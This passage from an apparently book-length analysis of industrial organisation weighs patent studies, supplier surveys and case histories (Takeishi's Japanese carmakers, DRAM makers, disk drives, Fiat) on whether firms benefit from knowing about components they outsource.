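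The argument from practice is strongest for work whose faults show only in the method, because the buyer cannot detect a wrong method by testing. Even there, the claim that only those who do the work can judge it goes too far, given Collins's marks and the judges of the vault. But Collins needed about ten years of near-constant contact to reach that level, and few firms would pay an engineer to spend that long in conversation. A firm would probably learn faster by having a few people do some of the work.

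## Do large firms really master more technologies than they make?

Engineers who keep working on a technology sometimes invent things that their employer patents, so patents can be used to check whether the aero-engine makers were unusual in knowing more than they made. In the 1990s Pari Patel and Keith Pavitt, at the University of Sussex, used patents to map the knowledge of several hundred of the world's largest manufacturers.

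Patel and Pavitt reasoned that a patent examiner who grants a patent has judged that the applicant can improve the technology in that field. They first had to find each company's patents, many of which are in the names of subsidiaries. One later version of the data had about 4,500 names for 463 companies. They combined the US patent office's detailed classes into 34 technical fields, such as semiconductors, organic chemicals, and instruments and controls. They could then compare the fields in which a firm patents with the products it sells.

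### Measuring relative advantage

A raw count makes every large company look strong in every busy field. The index of revealed technological advantage, which Prencipe used for engine controls, corrects for this:

RTA = (a / A) ÷ (t / T)

Here a and A are the firm's and all firms' patents in one field, and t and T are their patents in all fields.

Patel and Pavitt (1995), in *Technological Competencies in the World's Largest Firms*, combined the index with the share of the firm's own patents that fall in the field. They called a field core if it had more than 3 percent of the firm's patents, which is roughly what each field would get if the firm spread its patents evenly. They called it distinctive if the index was above 2, and background if the index was between 0.5 and 2. An imaginary carmaker that holds 1 percent of all patents (1,000 of 100,000) but 5 percent of those on vehicles has an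 index of 5 there. Its profile might look like this:

| Field | Carmaker's patents | All patents in the field | Share of carmaker's patents | RTA | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 250 | 5,000 | 25% | 5 | Core, distinctive |
| Instruments | 100 | 10,000 | 10% | 1 | Core, background |
| Other transport | 20 | 500 | 2% | 4 | Niche, distinctive |
| Materials | 15 | 2,000 | 1.5% | 0.75 | Niche, background |

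The second row matters most for a buyer. This carmaker puts a lot of effort into instruments but is no better at them than a typical firm of its size. Patel and Pavitt plotted a real car company with ten of these core background fields, which held 64 percent of its patents. An electrical company had eight, with 47 percent, and a chemical company had only one, with 7 percent.

### How widely large firms patent

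Patel and Pavitt studied 440 firms that each received more than 50 US patents between 1981 and 1990. About 96 percent of them patented in more than ten of 34 technical fields, and 44 percent in more than twenty. Motor vehicle makers had only 29 percent of their patents in transport technology, compared with 45 percent in non-electrical machinery and 21 percent in electrical and electronic fields. After adjusting for firm size and how heavily firms patented, aircraft companies were active in about eight more fields than food companies. Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt would predict this difference, since an aircraft's parts affect one another far more than a food product's ingredients do.

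Patel (1999), in *Measurement and Analysis of Technological Competencies of Large Firms*, listed a few core fields for each industry and calculated how much the industry's firms patented outside them. The sample was 463 firms from Europe, Japan and North America, and the figures below are for 1991 to 1996.

| Industry | Core fields | Patents outside the core |
|---|---|---|
| Aerospace | Aerospace, general machinery, power plants | 74% |
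| Motor vehicles and parts | Vehicle engineering, general machinery, other transport | 62% |
| Electrical and electronics | Telecommunications, semiconductors, electrical devices, computers, image and sound | 35% |
| Pharmaceuticals | Organic chemicals, drugs and bioengineering | 18% |
| All 463 firms | | 42% |

These percentages are easy to misread because Patel identified the core fields from the patents themselves, as those in which an industry's firms had both a large share of their patents and a high index. A patent outside the core is therefore in a field where the industry doesn't stand out, but the firm may still make products in that field. The percentages also depend on the number of core fields. Adding a sixth to electronics would lower its figure without any change in what electronics firms knew.

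Granstrand, Patel and Pavitt concluded in *Multi-technology corporations* (1997) that large firms' technological competencies covered a wider range of sectors than their production, and that the range was growing. For *Largest Firms' Patterns of Technological and Business Diversification*, Piscitello combined two datasets to track the sectors in which 248 of the largest firms had sales. The average firm had sales in about three of 42 sectors in both 1978 and 1993, while firms typically had patents in a large number of the 56 technical fields. This supports the 1997 conclusion, although both counts depend on how finely sectors and technologies are divided. For example, General Electric had patents in more than 300 of the US patent office's 430 classes, according to *Mapping Firms' Locations in Technological Space* (2019), but that does not mean it knew ten times as much as a firm with patents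 in 30 of Patel and Pavitt's 34 fields.

Many large electronics firms concentrated on fewer businesses during the 1980s, but Gambardella and Torrisi (1998), in *Does technological convergence imply convergence in markets?*, found no sign that they had narrowed their technology. If a firm's knowledge simply followed its products, its patents should have narrowed too. The study followed the 32 largest American and European electronics firms from 1984 to 1992, using patents and data on new subsidiaries, acquisitions and collaborative agreements. Firms that narrowed their businesses performed better, and so did firms with more diverse technology.

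This is better evidence than a count at a single date, because the same firms narrowed their range of businesses but not their technology. It covers only nine years, though, and knowledge of an abandoned business might fade slowly, as it did at the carmaker whose engineer spoke to Takeishi. Gambardella and Torrisi also didn't find that these firms had broadened their technology.

### Whether the range was growing

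The evidence that large firms had broad knowledge is stronger than the evidence that their knowledge was getting broader. Between 1969–74 and 1985–90, 234 of the firms Patel and Pavitt studied increased the number of fields in which they patented, and 185 reduced it. Almost all the Japanese firms widened their range, while most American firms narrowed theirs. Patel and Pavitt doubted that the American firms were really losing ground. American firms were patenting at home, where a rise in fees may have discouraged minor applications, while Japanese firms were patenting more abroad as they caught up.

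Patel found a clearer trend between 1980–85 and 1991–96. The range grew by at least two fields at 48 percent of firms and shrank by at least two at 17 percent. To check whether acquisitions explained this, Patel recalculated the figures for 323 of the firms using their 1984 ownership. The result changed for only 48 of them, and slightly more firms widened their range in the corrected figures.

Another problem is that Patel counted a firm as active in a field once it had five patents there, so a firm could seem to enter new fields just by patenting more. A firm with four patents in each of ten minor fields would count as active in none of them. If it doubled its patenting without changing the mix, it would have eight in each and seem to have entered all ten. American patenting grew very quickly from the early 1980s, and firms that increased their share of patents also tended to add fields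 in Patel's data.

An index that uses only the shares of patents in each field avoids this, because doubling every count doesn't change the shares. Mendonça's *The revolution within* applied one to the same firms, grouped into 14 industries. Five industries broadened between the early 1980s and the early 1990s, three stayed about the same and six narrowed. Grouping can hide some broadening, because an industry could look unchanged even if every company in it moved into fields its rivals already occupied. Still, a general broadening should show up in more than five of the 14 industries.

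Knowledge of electronics and computing spread to other industries. Mendonça found that telecommunications, semiconductors, computers, and image and sound equipment rose from 9.7 percent of the motor vehicle industry's patents in 1981–85 to 15.8 percent in 1991–96. In the metals industry, the share of these technologies rose from 2.2 to 7.4 percent. Carmakers were buying much of their electronics at the time, so the increase in the motor vehicle industry looks like firms learning about parts they didn't make. But Patel's category for that industry includes parts makers, so some of the patents may belong to suppliers.

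### Italian exporters and the opposite result

Dosi, Grazzi and Moschella (2015), in *What do firms know?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied Italian exporters that had applied for American or European patents between 1996 and 2006 and later received them, and used customs records to find what each firm exported in 2006. To compare technologies with products, they converted both the patents and the exports into the categories of one detailed industry classification.

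Dosi, Grazzi and Moschella compared 2,826 firms. Two-thirds patented in a single field, while about 39 percent exported ten or more kinds of product. Only between 71 and 100 firms, or about 3 percent, patented in more fields than they had products. The exact number isn't available because counts of ten or more are grouped together. The researchers called these "Pavitt" firms and thought they were mostly limited to a few large patent holders. Even this may overstate the support for Pavitt's view, because 29 of the 35 firms that patented in at least ten fields also exported at least ten products.

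*A new mapping of technological interdependence* (2023) cites a 2017 journal article for the view that most firms are more diversified in products than in technologies.

Some of the disagreement comes from the samples. Patel and Pavitt left out any firm with 50 patents or fewer, while about 42 percent of the Italian firms had exactly one, and a firm with one patent rarely appears in several fields. Matching patents to products is also imprecise, because it relies on an algorithm that estimates which industry a patent is likely to serve. Among firms with a single product, only about 17 percent of the patents matched that product, and some of the mismatches are probably errors. Customs records are an imperfect measure of what a firm makes, because it may export goods that another company made.

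More fundamentally, patents can understate what a firm knows. A firm that makes ten products must know something about making all ten, yet Dosi, Grazzi and Moschella found that most firms patent in fewer areas than they sell in. In *Patents to Products*, Argente, Baslandze and colleagues linked patents to consumer goods and found that at least half of product innovation came from firms that never patent. A furniture maker can bring out new chairs for decades without a patent, and a patent count would suggest that it knew nothing about chairs.

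So the Italian result is a good reason not to extend the claim to ordinary manufacturers based on patents, but it doesn't show that the claim is false for them. A firm with twelve products and patents in three fields may also understand the motors it buys, and neither count would include that knowledge.

### What a patent count leaves out

"Master" is too strong a word for what Patel and Pavitt measured. They counted a firm as active in a field if it had at least one patent there in ten years. When they required ten patents, the proportion of firms active in more than ten fields fell from over 95 percent to just over 30 percent. The stricter test is unfair to smaller patent holders, since a firm with 60 patents can't have ten in more than six fields. A measure that uses neither threshold gives a result in between. At 64 percent of the firms, six to ten fields accounted for 90 percent of the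 patents. That is still a broad range, but much of the firms' activity in other fields was slight.

Patents also record only knowledge that somebody wrote down. Patel and Pavitt replied that written and tacit knowledge go together, and that patents rank firms much as research spending and the opinions of other engineers do, both of which also reflect tacit knowledge. This supports using patents to judge which firms are strong overall, but it is weaker evidence that they capture a carmaker's knowledge of brakes, which may belong to three engineers who read suppliers' drawings all day and have never invented a brake. Similarly, Collins could judge gravitational-wave physics without contributing to it, and a patent database would not show that expertise.

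Patent counts can also overstate a firm's knowledge after people leave. If a firm closed its instruments laboratory in 1983, it would still count as active in instruments for all of 1981 to 1990 because of its 1981 patents, even though it might no longer employ anyone who understands the instruments it needs to buy.

Patel and Pavitt considered software the main gap in their patent data, because firms often protected it by copyright instead. Mendonça thought the gap led to an underestimate of what aerospace firms knew, since engine controls had gone digital. An engine maker like Company C, which bought the hardware for its controls but wrote the core software, would appear to know less than it did.

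Companies file some patents mainly for bargaining. A company that holds patents its rivals need can trade licences with them when they accuse it of infringement, so it may file in a field it has no plans to develop. Argente and colleagues found that market leaders in consumer goods relied on patents more than their followers did but introduced new products at a lower rate, which is consistent with some of the leaders' patents being defensive. Mendonça saw little sign that the patent boom had distorted the figures for computing and electronics, because citations per patent had risen. That is only partly reassuring, because other inventors may cite a useful idea whatever its owner's reason for patenting it. Someone at the firm still had to know enough to make each invention, so patents filed for bargaining exaggerate the breadth of a firm's knowledge but do reflect some of it.

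### Whether the extra knowledge is for overseeing suppliers

Knowing exactly which technologies firms have mastered would not explain why they did so. Mendonça (2002) wrote in *The ICT Component of Technological Diversification* that patent data could not reveal firms' motives, and that finding them would take case studies. Researchers still use patents to study what firms know, with the same caution. *From centrality to productivity* (2026) tracks how firms enter new fields and spread their patents across them, but does not try to infer their intentions.

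Patel and Pavitt explained the background fields partly by saying that firms need them for production. Carmakers patent machinery because they run factories, so that knowledge is part of making cars. A firm may also patent a component that it makes for itself, or explore a technology because it hopes to enter a new business. But Patel added that large firms need some of this breadth to coordinate their own innovations with those of their suppliers, which is close to the argument from aero-engines.

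One pattern in the data does favour that reading. Computers, biotechnology and materials were the fields in which the most additional firms started to patent after the early 1970s. According to other research that Patel and Pavitt cite, firms also formed new alliances with outsiders most vigorously in these fields. If buying knowledge could replace having it, firms should have stopped learning where they could get help. Instead, they seem to have kept learning while getting help, as Company C did with engine controls. But these are totals for whole fields, and the firms that formed the alliances may not be the ones that started to patent.

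Settling the question requires knowing which parts each firm bought. Prencipe knew this for engine controls, so he could tell that Company C was patenting in a technology whose hardware it bought from suppliers. Patel and Pavitt did not have this information for their 440 firms, so their data cannot distinguish a carmaker that patents improvements to brakes it buys from one that patents improvements to brakes it makes.

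## Do buyers who know more get better parts? Japanese automakers

Suppliers are well placed to judge whether a buyer that understands a part gets a better one, which can't be determined from patent counts. A company that designs brakes for five carmakers can see how much each customer's engineers understand and how good each brake turns out to be.

In a chapter of *Engineered in Japan* (1995), Jeffrey Liker and three colleagues reported that 22 percent of American subsystem suppliers, but only 5 percent of Toyota's, complained that their customers lacked technical knowledge. The figures probably come from a survey that *Supplier involvement in automotive component design* (Liker, Kamath and colleagues, 1996) describes. In 1993, 143 Japanese and 189 American suppliers answered questions about their largest domestic customer.

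American carmakers involved suppliers in design about as much as Japanese carmakers did. *Supplier involvement in component design*, a University of Michigan thesis on about 300 suppliers in the two countries, found no significant difference either, though it may draw on the same survey. So the American suppliers probably didn't complain more just because their customers had handed them more of the design. Liker and colleagues thought Japanese carmakers controlled their suppliers less through trust than through target prices, performance monitoring, competition and mutual dependence. Some of this takes knowledge, since a carmaker can't set a demanding but realistic price without a fair idea of what the part costs to make.

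The percentages may be based on very few firms. If 40 suppliers answered about Toyota, for example, 5 percent would be two suppliers. The percentages also don't measure whether the customers who knew less got worse parts.

### Comparing customers of the same supplier

Takeishi picked 15 suppliers that sold a component to at least seven Japanese carmakers, including at least four of the five largest, and nine agreed to take part. In April 1997 he asked each of the nine to choose one recent black-box project for each of its major customers. This gave him 45 projects, three to seven per supplier, on engine, brake, chassis, body and electrical parts. The suppliers had made about three-quarters of the detailed drawings and had worked with each carmaker for more than ten years.

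The person in charge of each project, such as its chief engineer, answered 18 questions about how much the carmaker's engineers knew. The answers ran from 1 (much less than the supplier's own engineers) through 3 (about the same) to 5 (much more). Fifteen questions concerned the part itself, including its materials, durability, manufacturing process and labour costs, and their average is the score for component knowledge. The other three concerned architectural knowledge, which covers whether the part fits and works well with the parts around it and how easily the carmaker can install it. Takeishi averaged the component and architectural scores to get overall knowledge, so the three architectural questions together count as much as the other fifteen.

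The same person rated the finished design on 13 criteria, such as performance, weight, cost, durability and coordination with other parts. They gave each criterion one mark for the supplier's own satisfaction and another for how the part compared with those in competing cars.

Takeishi subtracted each supplier's average from its scores before comparing the 45 projects, because some suppliers are more capable than others, some parts are harder to design, and some companies mark more generously. The table illustrates this with invented figures.

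| Project | Knowledge | Quality | Knowledge minus supplier's average | Quality minus supplier's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake maker, customer 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Brake maker, customer 2 | 3.0 | 4.4 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Lamp maker, customer 1 | 3.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Lamp maker, customer 2 | 4.5 | 3.4 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

Within each supplier, a customer that scores a point higher on knowledge gets a part that scores 0.4 higher on quality. The original scores alone make knowledge look harmful because the lamp maker's customers know more and get worse parts.

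### Engineers' knowledge and design quality

Takeishi then ran regressions, which estimate how quality changes with one factor while other measured factors stay the same. The other factors included how early and thoroughly the two firms solved problems together, how often their staff visited each other, and how much of the supplier's sales depended on that carmaker. He also allowed for the carmaker owning shares in the supplier, for new technology and for the use of computer design tools. These were the main estimates in 1999:

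| Estimate | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Overall knowledge | 0.297 | 0.137 |
| Component knowledge, with architectural knowledge in the same equation | 0.115 | 0.095 |
| Architectural knowledge, with component knowledge in the same equation | 0.173 | 0.081 |
| Extra effect of overall knowledge when the technology is new | 1.274 | 0.484 |
| Extra effect of component knowledge when the technology is new | 0.683 | 0.352 |
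| Extra effect of architectural knowledge when the technology is new | 0.579 | 0.476 |

A carmaker whose engineers scored one point higher on knowledge tended to get a part that scored about 0.3 higher on quality. One point is a big difference on this scale and could separate engineers who know less than the supplier from engineers who know as much. Visits between the firms were also linked to better parts, and more reliably. One point of knowledge went with about the same gain in quality as 14 more days a year of each kind of visit, such as the carmaker's engineers going to the supplier's factory.

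The standard error measures how far an estimate might be off by chance, and researchers usually want a coefficient to be at least twice its standard error. The coefficient for overall knowledge is 2.2 times its standard error. But subtracting nine supplier averages uses up some of the information in 45 projects, and the other statistics in the 1999 paper imply that Takeishi's standard errors don't allow for this. Allowing for it would raise the standard error to about 0.155, and the plausible range for the coefficient would then run from slightly below zero to about 0.6. Takeishi reports, however, that two other ways of controlling for differences between suppliers gave similar results.

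Takeishi concluded that architectural knowledge matters more than component knowledge in ordinary projects. A sales manager at one supplier told him that "a good component needs effective coordination," and that coordination is the carmaker's expertise, not the supplier's. This makes sense, but the evidence for it is weak. The gap between the estimates for architectural knowledge (0.173) and component knowledge (0.115) is only about half its likely error. Those estimates also cover all the projects. When Takeishi let the effects differ for new technology, the basic estimates shrank to 0.092 for architectural knowledge and 0.019 for component knowledge, and neither was clearly different from zero.

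### When the technology is new to the supplier

To find out whether knowledge matters more in some projects than in others, Takeishi added an interaction term, which is a variable made by multiplying two others, here knowledge and new technology. Without it, the regression would assume that one more point of knowledge is worth the same in every project. With it, the gain in quality from one more point of knowledge is

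0.132 + 1.274 × N

where N stands for new technology. If N is 1 for a project with new technology and 0 for any other, a point of knowledge is worth about 1.4 points of quality in the new projects and 0.13 in the rest. Takeishi subtracted supplier averages from N as well, which changes these figures slightly. For a supplier with one new-technology project out of five, N becomes 0.8 for that project and −0.2 for the others, so a point of knowledge is worth about 1.15 in the new project and −0.12 in the ordinary ones. The difference is 1.274 either way.

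A knowledgeable customer made little measurable difference when the supplier was using technology it already knew, and a large difference when the technology was new to the supplier. The size of that large difference is very uncertain, and with a corrected standard error it could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to 2.4. Takeishi counted technology as new only if the supplier had a completely new design or production process based on technology it had not used before. He did not say in 1999 how many of the 45 projects qualified, and a few of them could account for the result.

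The supplier's engineers also scored the carmaker's engineers' knowledge relative to their own. When a technology was new to the supplier, its engineers presumably knew less than usual, so a carmaker could score a 3 without knowing much. A high score in such a project may mean only that the two firms were learning together.

Takeishi claims, more specifically, that component knowledge matters most in these projects. The estimates of 0.683 and 0.579 are too close to rank, given their standard errors. When he added the interactions for component and architectural knowledge separately, only the one for component knowledge significantly improved the regression's fit. That favours component knowledge a little, but two very similar estimates can easily fall on either side of a significance threshold.

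His interviews support the claim better, especially the one about the carmaker that fell behind its rivals because it could not evaluate new components. They also suggested that suppliers of new technology needed more architectural knowledge than usual, since they had to work out with the carmaker how the part would fit into the car. He therefore advised carmakers and suppliers to divide knowledge clearly for established technology, but to overlap for new technology, with each side understanding both the part and how it connects to the rest of the car.

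This advice is hard to follow because a carmaker needs the component knowledge before the new technology arrives, and in most projects the knowledge will bring little benefit. Takeishi added that the competitive advantage it gives fades after the project ends, since competitors can take the part apart or learn about it from a shared supplier. He accepted that some carmakers might reasonably spend the money elsewhere and let others adopt new components first.

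### From the 1999 paper to the 2002 article

Takeishi published the study in 2002 as *Knowledge Partitioning in the Interfirm Division of Labor*. Its conclusions are the same as in 1999. The carmaker's knowledge is associated with better design. Architectural knowledge matters more in regular projects, and component knowledge matters when the technology is new to the supplier.

Researchers often standardize estimates so that each reflects a typical amount of variation in its factor, which makes the comparison fairer. In the 1999 version of Takeishi's paper, the standardized interaction for component knowledge was 50 percent larger than the one for architectural knowledge. In his March 2001 revision, it was 100 percent larger. This may be because he changed how he adjusted for supplier averages. He had subtracted them in some cases and divided by them in others, but in the revision he subtracted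 them in all cases. The interaction for component knowledge is larger in both versions, but how much larger depends on choices like this one.

The published abstract also describes a trade-off between component and architectural knowledge. In the earlier versions, the correlation between them was −0.152, and one that strong would arise by chance about a third of the time if the two were unrelated. The trade-off may well be real, because an engineer who moves between parts has less time to master any one of them, but the case for it rests much more on that argument and on interviews than on the correlation.

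### Other explanations for the result

The most serious problem is that one person rated both the customer's knowledge and the quality of the part. An engineer who enjoyed a project may remember the customer as clever and the part as good. Subtracting supplier averages doesn't solve this, because different people at the same supplier rated different carmakers, and a generous rater would raise both scores for the project they rated. Takeishi asked a senior person at each supplier to look for strange answers and corrected those they found. He also argued that people who had been promised confidentiality had little reason to flatter an outside company. This makes deliberate flattery unlikely, but an honest engineer's general impression could still affect every answer.

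The three questions on architectural knowledge also reappear almost word for word among the 13 points for quality. They covered installation, physical fit and working together with other parts. A supplier that thought a brake fitted the car well would naturally say that the carmaker's engineers understood fit. This could explain part of the apparent advantage of architectural knowledge.

It is also unclear whether buyers' knowledge led to better parts. Takeishi surveyed each project once, after it had ended, so a good project may have taught the carmaker's engineers much of what they knew by then. Knowledge and good parts could also both come from something else, since a carmaker that pays well and plans carefully will probably hire strong engineers and get good parts. Comparing customers of the same supplier controls for differences between suppliers but not between carmakers. Takeishi couldn't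 have controlled for carmaker differences in every project, because one supplier would not name the carmakers in its six projects.

Suppliers might also give their best engineers to the customers who ask the hardest questions. A carmaker's knowledge would then improve the part because it attracts better engineers, not because the carmaker gives the supplier better advice. The carmaker would benefit either way, but not all carmakers could get the best engineers at once, since a supplier has only so many.

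The sample is also small and unusual. Takeishi warned that the projects were not chosen at random and that suppliers may have picked their best work or the projects they remembered well. The suppliers were mostly leading firms with long customer relationships, and the study covered only Japan in the 1990s. He also chose cars partly because their parts depend on one another, and he expected a buyer's knowledge to matter less for more modular products, so his results are weak evidence about products such as computers.

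Even if the link is causal, a carmaker can't tell from it how much knowledge is enough. The regression gives one average gain per point, so it can't show whether the benefit levels off at some stage, such as when a firm's engineers can write a good specification. The quality score includes the cost of the part but not the salaries of the carmaker's engineers who understand it.

### Coordination inside the carmaker

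A carmaker that employs a brake expert can still give its supplier confusing instructions. Takeishi (2001), in *Bridging inter- and intra-firm boundaries*, argued that to get better parts, a carmaker must coordinate its own departments as well as its work with the supplier. He wrote that outsourcing does not work well "without extensive internal effort".

The 1997 survey shows what such effort could involve. The supplier's engineer reported whether the carmaker had linked its engineering requirements to its price, raised the target price when it asked for more, and considered neighbouring parts in its early requirements. If purchasing staff set a price before the chassis engineers have settled the loads, the supplier may design the part twice. Carmakers that scored higher on this early, coordinated problem solving got better parts even when their engineers were no more knowledgeable.

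Takeishi used the same data for both articles, so the 2001 article is not independent support. In a separate test, Schroeder, Mallick and Luo (2010) found that involving suppliers did more for product development in firms that coordinated well internally. But they studied coordination rather than knowledge, and they measured performance against each firm's own targets, so a firm with easy targets could look successful.

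### Later tests

There seems to be no direct replication that asks suppliers in another country or decade to rate several customers and then compares the parts. The closest studies test related claims. Lee and Veloso's *Interfirm innovation under uncertainty* used patents on car emission controls rather than people's impressions. It sorted carmakers' and suppliers' patents into component and architectural innovations and compared periods of high and low uncertainty between 1970 and 1998, using government regulations that forced the industry to develop new technology. This is a good way to study how firms divide knowledge when technology is uncertain, but patents don't show whether the carmaker got a better part.

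Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies of whether the boundaries between organizations match the technical boundaries in what they make. They concluded that in industries where technology changes quickly, firms probably do better if they know about more than the work they do themselves. This agrees with Takeishi's finding on new technology and extends it well beyond cars. But the review probably includes his study and covers many kinds of organization and outcome, so it supports the general direction of his result and not its size.

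## When can a firm safely drop knowledge of a component?

The carmakers Takeishi studied gained little from understanding a part when the supplier already knew the technology it was using. As Sanchez and Mahoney's argument implies, a carmaker could therefore save money by dropping its knowledge of such parts if it could be sure the technology would stay familiar. Some disk drive makers, memory chip makers and carmakers have dropped such knowledge despite the risk that the technology would change, while some competitors in each industry kept the knowledge.

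### Disk drives and the modularity trap

A hard disk drive stores data as tiny magnetized areas on a spinning disk. A head flying just above the surface writes and reads them. In the 1980s the head was usually a small coil, and each passing area produced a voltage in it. Drive makers could buy heads from one specialist and disks from another, because engineers knew fairly well how the two would work together.

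To store more data, engineers made the magnetized areas smaller. This weakened the signal, according to Bajorek's (2014) history for the Computer History Museum, and the head had to fly closer to the disk. The magneto-resistive head solved the problem with a thin strip whose electrical resistance changes in a magnetic field. IBM began selling drives that used it in the early 1990s.

The new head changed what most of the other parts had to do. The strip can only read, so the head needs a separate element for writing, and the system that positions the head has to correct for the small gap between the two. The electronics have to send a steady current through the strip and clean up a distorted signal. If the strip touches a bump on the disk, friction heats it and changes its resistance, and the drive may misread the change as data. Drive makers therefore had to develop better disks and electronics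 together with the new heads.

Chesbrough and Kusunoki used this episode to explain the modularity trap. A drive maker organized around buying separate parts had nobody who could work on all of them at once. They also described the opposite trap, in which a company keeps coordinating everything itself after the interfaces have become standard. Chesbrough (2005) writes in *Towards a Dynamics of Modularity* that a company's past habits make such traps harder to escape.

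Fujitsu was their example of a company that coped, and its publications suggest why. The February 1991 issue of its technical journal (Fujitsu, 1991) contained articles by its engineers on thin-film heads, thin-film disks and the structure of high-performance drives. When the new head arrived, the people who understood each part already worked for the same company. Fujitsu kept up this research for at least another decade. In Fujitsu (2002), its laboratories announced a more advanced read head that they expected to sell within two to four years.

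But Fujitsu also made heads. In 2004 it planned to move head processing and assembly into a joint venture in the Philippines, owned 66 percent by TDK and 34 percent by Fujitsu, according to *Fujitsu and TDK Plan Strategic Alliance in Hard Disk Drive Head Business* (2004). So Fujitsu's success in the 1990s is evidence for combining knowledge of heads with production, and doesn't show that knowledge alone would have been enough.

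Knowledge of components also did not help disk drive makers when the market changed rather than the technology. Clayton Christensen's history, *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry*, describes how large integrated firms led the industry in its early years. They developed the new components their main customers needed but ignored a series of new market segments.

### Memory chips

The best evidence on firms that know about components they don't make comes from *What Firms Make vs. What They Know* (Kapoor and Adner, 2012). It covers all 36 firms that sold dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the main working memory of computers, on the open market between 1974 and 2005, a period with 12 new generations of chip. DRAM is nearly identical from one maker to the next, so firms could be judged by how soon they brought out each generation.

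A new generation of memory chips stores more data, which requires smaller circuits. Alignment equipment prints the circuits by shining ultraviolet light through a mask that carries their pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with resist, a light-sensitive chemical. Some chip makers produced their own masks, and others bought them. None produced resist, and only Hitachi produced alignment equipment.

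Kapoor and Adner measured a firm's knowledge of masks and resists by counting its patent applications on them in the three years before it launched a chip generation. With industry experts, they sorted the generations into two types. In incremental generations, the mask, resist and equipment each improved, while in architectural ones the links between them also changed. For example, for the 64K chip, makers switched from exposing the whole wafer at once to scanning light gradually across it, which changed how the mask and the equipment had to work together.

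The 2009 working paper behind the article shows how far firms that bought masks lagged behind firms that made them:

| Type of generation | Lag with average knowledge | Lag with more knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental | 2.5 quarters | 1 quarter |
| Architectural | 5 quarters | 2.7 quarters |

More knowledge here means one standard deviation above average on both masks and resists, a large but not extraordinary difference. That much knowledge made up for about 60 percent of the lag in incremental generations and a little under half in architectural ones. Firms that made their own masks kept the lead in both kinds of generation and were first to market in 10 of the 12 generations.

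Firms that buy masks may differ from firms that make them in other ways that affect how soon they launch. Kapoor and Adner corrected for this statistically, and their results were consistent when they allowed for lasting differences between firms. But a company that spent more on all its research during one generation would still have both more patents and an earlier launch, so some of the apparent benefit of component knowledge may come from research in general.

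The interface view does not easily explain the incremental generations, in which the links between the parts held but a firm that lacked knowledge of a component still lost time. Interviews explain why. A manager at a mask supplier said that how its technology works depends on how the customer combines it with other technologies, so the two firms go back and forth until production starts. Masks are typically redesigned three or four times between the laboratory and the factory. A technical manager at a large chip maker said that buying resist without any expertise "will be a disaster for developing the new technology".

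Knowledge of resists helped only firms that also bought their masks. One expert thought this was because firms that rely on suppliers for most of their technology have more reason to become good at managing them. If that is right, a company will gain little from a few resist experts unless it involves them in choosing suppliers, writing contracts and judging samples.

The same data allow a rough estimate of what the knowledge is worth. The market averaged about $497 million a quarter during the first two years of the 64-megabit chip. Suppose a firm with a tenth of that market launches 1.5 quarters earlier because of what it knows. It gains about $75 million in sales, or $15 million in profit at a 20 percent margin. Generations arrived about every two and a half years, so the firm could spend up to about $6 million a year on the extra knowledge without losing money. If every generation were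 architectural, the limit would be about $9 million. The market share and margin are invented, and the estimate ignores whatever the firm learns by starting early. Even so, $6 million a year would pay for a few dozen engineers. A firm whose products sell for ten years without much change would gain far less from them.

### Cars

Knowledge of an individual part can also become more valuable as a technology stabilizes. Lee and Veloso found that suppliers dominated component innovation in emission controls, while carmakers led in architectural innovation. When new regulations made the technology uncertain, suppliers clearly moved towards architectural innovation. Carmakers moved towards components, but only relative to a trend that was already rising.

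The trend comes from the life cycle of the technology. Most inventions concern how the parts fit together until an industry agrees on a standard design, and after that most improve individual parts. Carmakers were therefore doing more component work just when, according to the interface view, they should have left it to suppliers. The patents don't show whether this was wise.

Suppliers of three-way catalytic converters had to learn about engines. These converters remove three pollutants from exhaust, but they work well only if the engine mixes air and fuel in almost exactly the right proportion.

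Fiat went furthest in outsourcing design. From the mid-1990s, it let suppliers design whole systems, including the dashboard, seats and safety equipment, according to *What Happens When You Outsource Too Much?* in MIT Sloan Management Review, which calls the company Alpha. Managers thought this was the right direction, partly because similar arrangements were common in the computer industry. Zirpoli and Becker's *The limits of design and engineering outsourcing* (2011) also discusses Fiat, as an unnamed European carmaker.

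Zirpoli and Becker (2017) described Fiat's outsourcing in *How to avoid innovation competence loss in R&D outsourcing*. They conducted 79 interviews at 19 companies between 1997 and 2008. By the end of the 1990s, suppliers engineered up to 85 percent of the value of the components in Fiat's new models. Fiat still designed its engines, sheet metal, chassis and suspensions, but the only engineers it kept for the outsourced systems were those who dealt with the suppliers.

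These engineers gradually lost their knowledge of the components, so the specifications they sent out early in a project were vague and incomplete. Suppliers then had to redesign parts, which raised costs and delayed the cars. The parts still fitted together physically, but there were problems with how the whole car behaved, which no supplier was responsible for. One manager explained that "you cannot integrate components performances you know very little about".

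Fiat nearly went bankrupt in 2004, but outsourcing was only one of its problems. Its range of models was shrinking while competitors were opening new segments, and poor sales alone could have caused much of the damage. The evidence that lost knowledge led to vague specifications and redesign is stronger, because Zirpoli and Becker interviewed people at the carmaker and at 16 of its main suppliers.

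After 2005 Fiat sorted its components by how strongly each one affected the performance customers cared about and how closely it depended on the rest of the car.

| | Small effect on what customers value | Large effect on what customers value |
|---|---|---|
| **Few links to the rest of the car** | Air conditioning: outsource with broad specifications | Brakes: outsource with very detailed specifications |
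| **Many links to the rest of the car** | Safety system: design jointly, with the supplier holding the component knowledge | Suspension: keep the design skills in-house |

Fiat gave up most of its knowledge only for the components in the left-hand column. The safety system is the doubtful case. Fine and Whitney would put it in their worst situation, because it is integral and Fiat didn't know how to make it. Customers also learn how good a safety system is only in a crash, so ranking parts by what customers notice may underrate parts whose faults rarely show.

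Other carmakers also had second thoughts about outsourcing. In *Agency, Structure, and the Dominance of OEMs*, Jacobides, MacDuffie and Tae (2015) found that carmakers themselves, both strong and weak, promoted modularity and outsourcing between 1997 and 2007, until the risks and costs became apparent. MacDuffie (2013) observed that firms often discover unexpected interdependencies while coordinating outsourced work, and then bring some of it back in-house.

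For decades carmakers bought electronic control units with the supplier's software already inside. They could leave the code to the supplier as long as each unit did one job, such as raising the windows, and exchanged simple messages with the others. Relying on suppliers for the code became a problem when carmakers wanted to update the whole car remotely and offer functions that draw on many systems at once.

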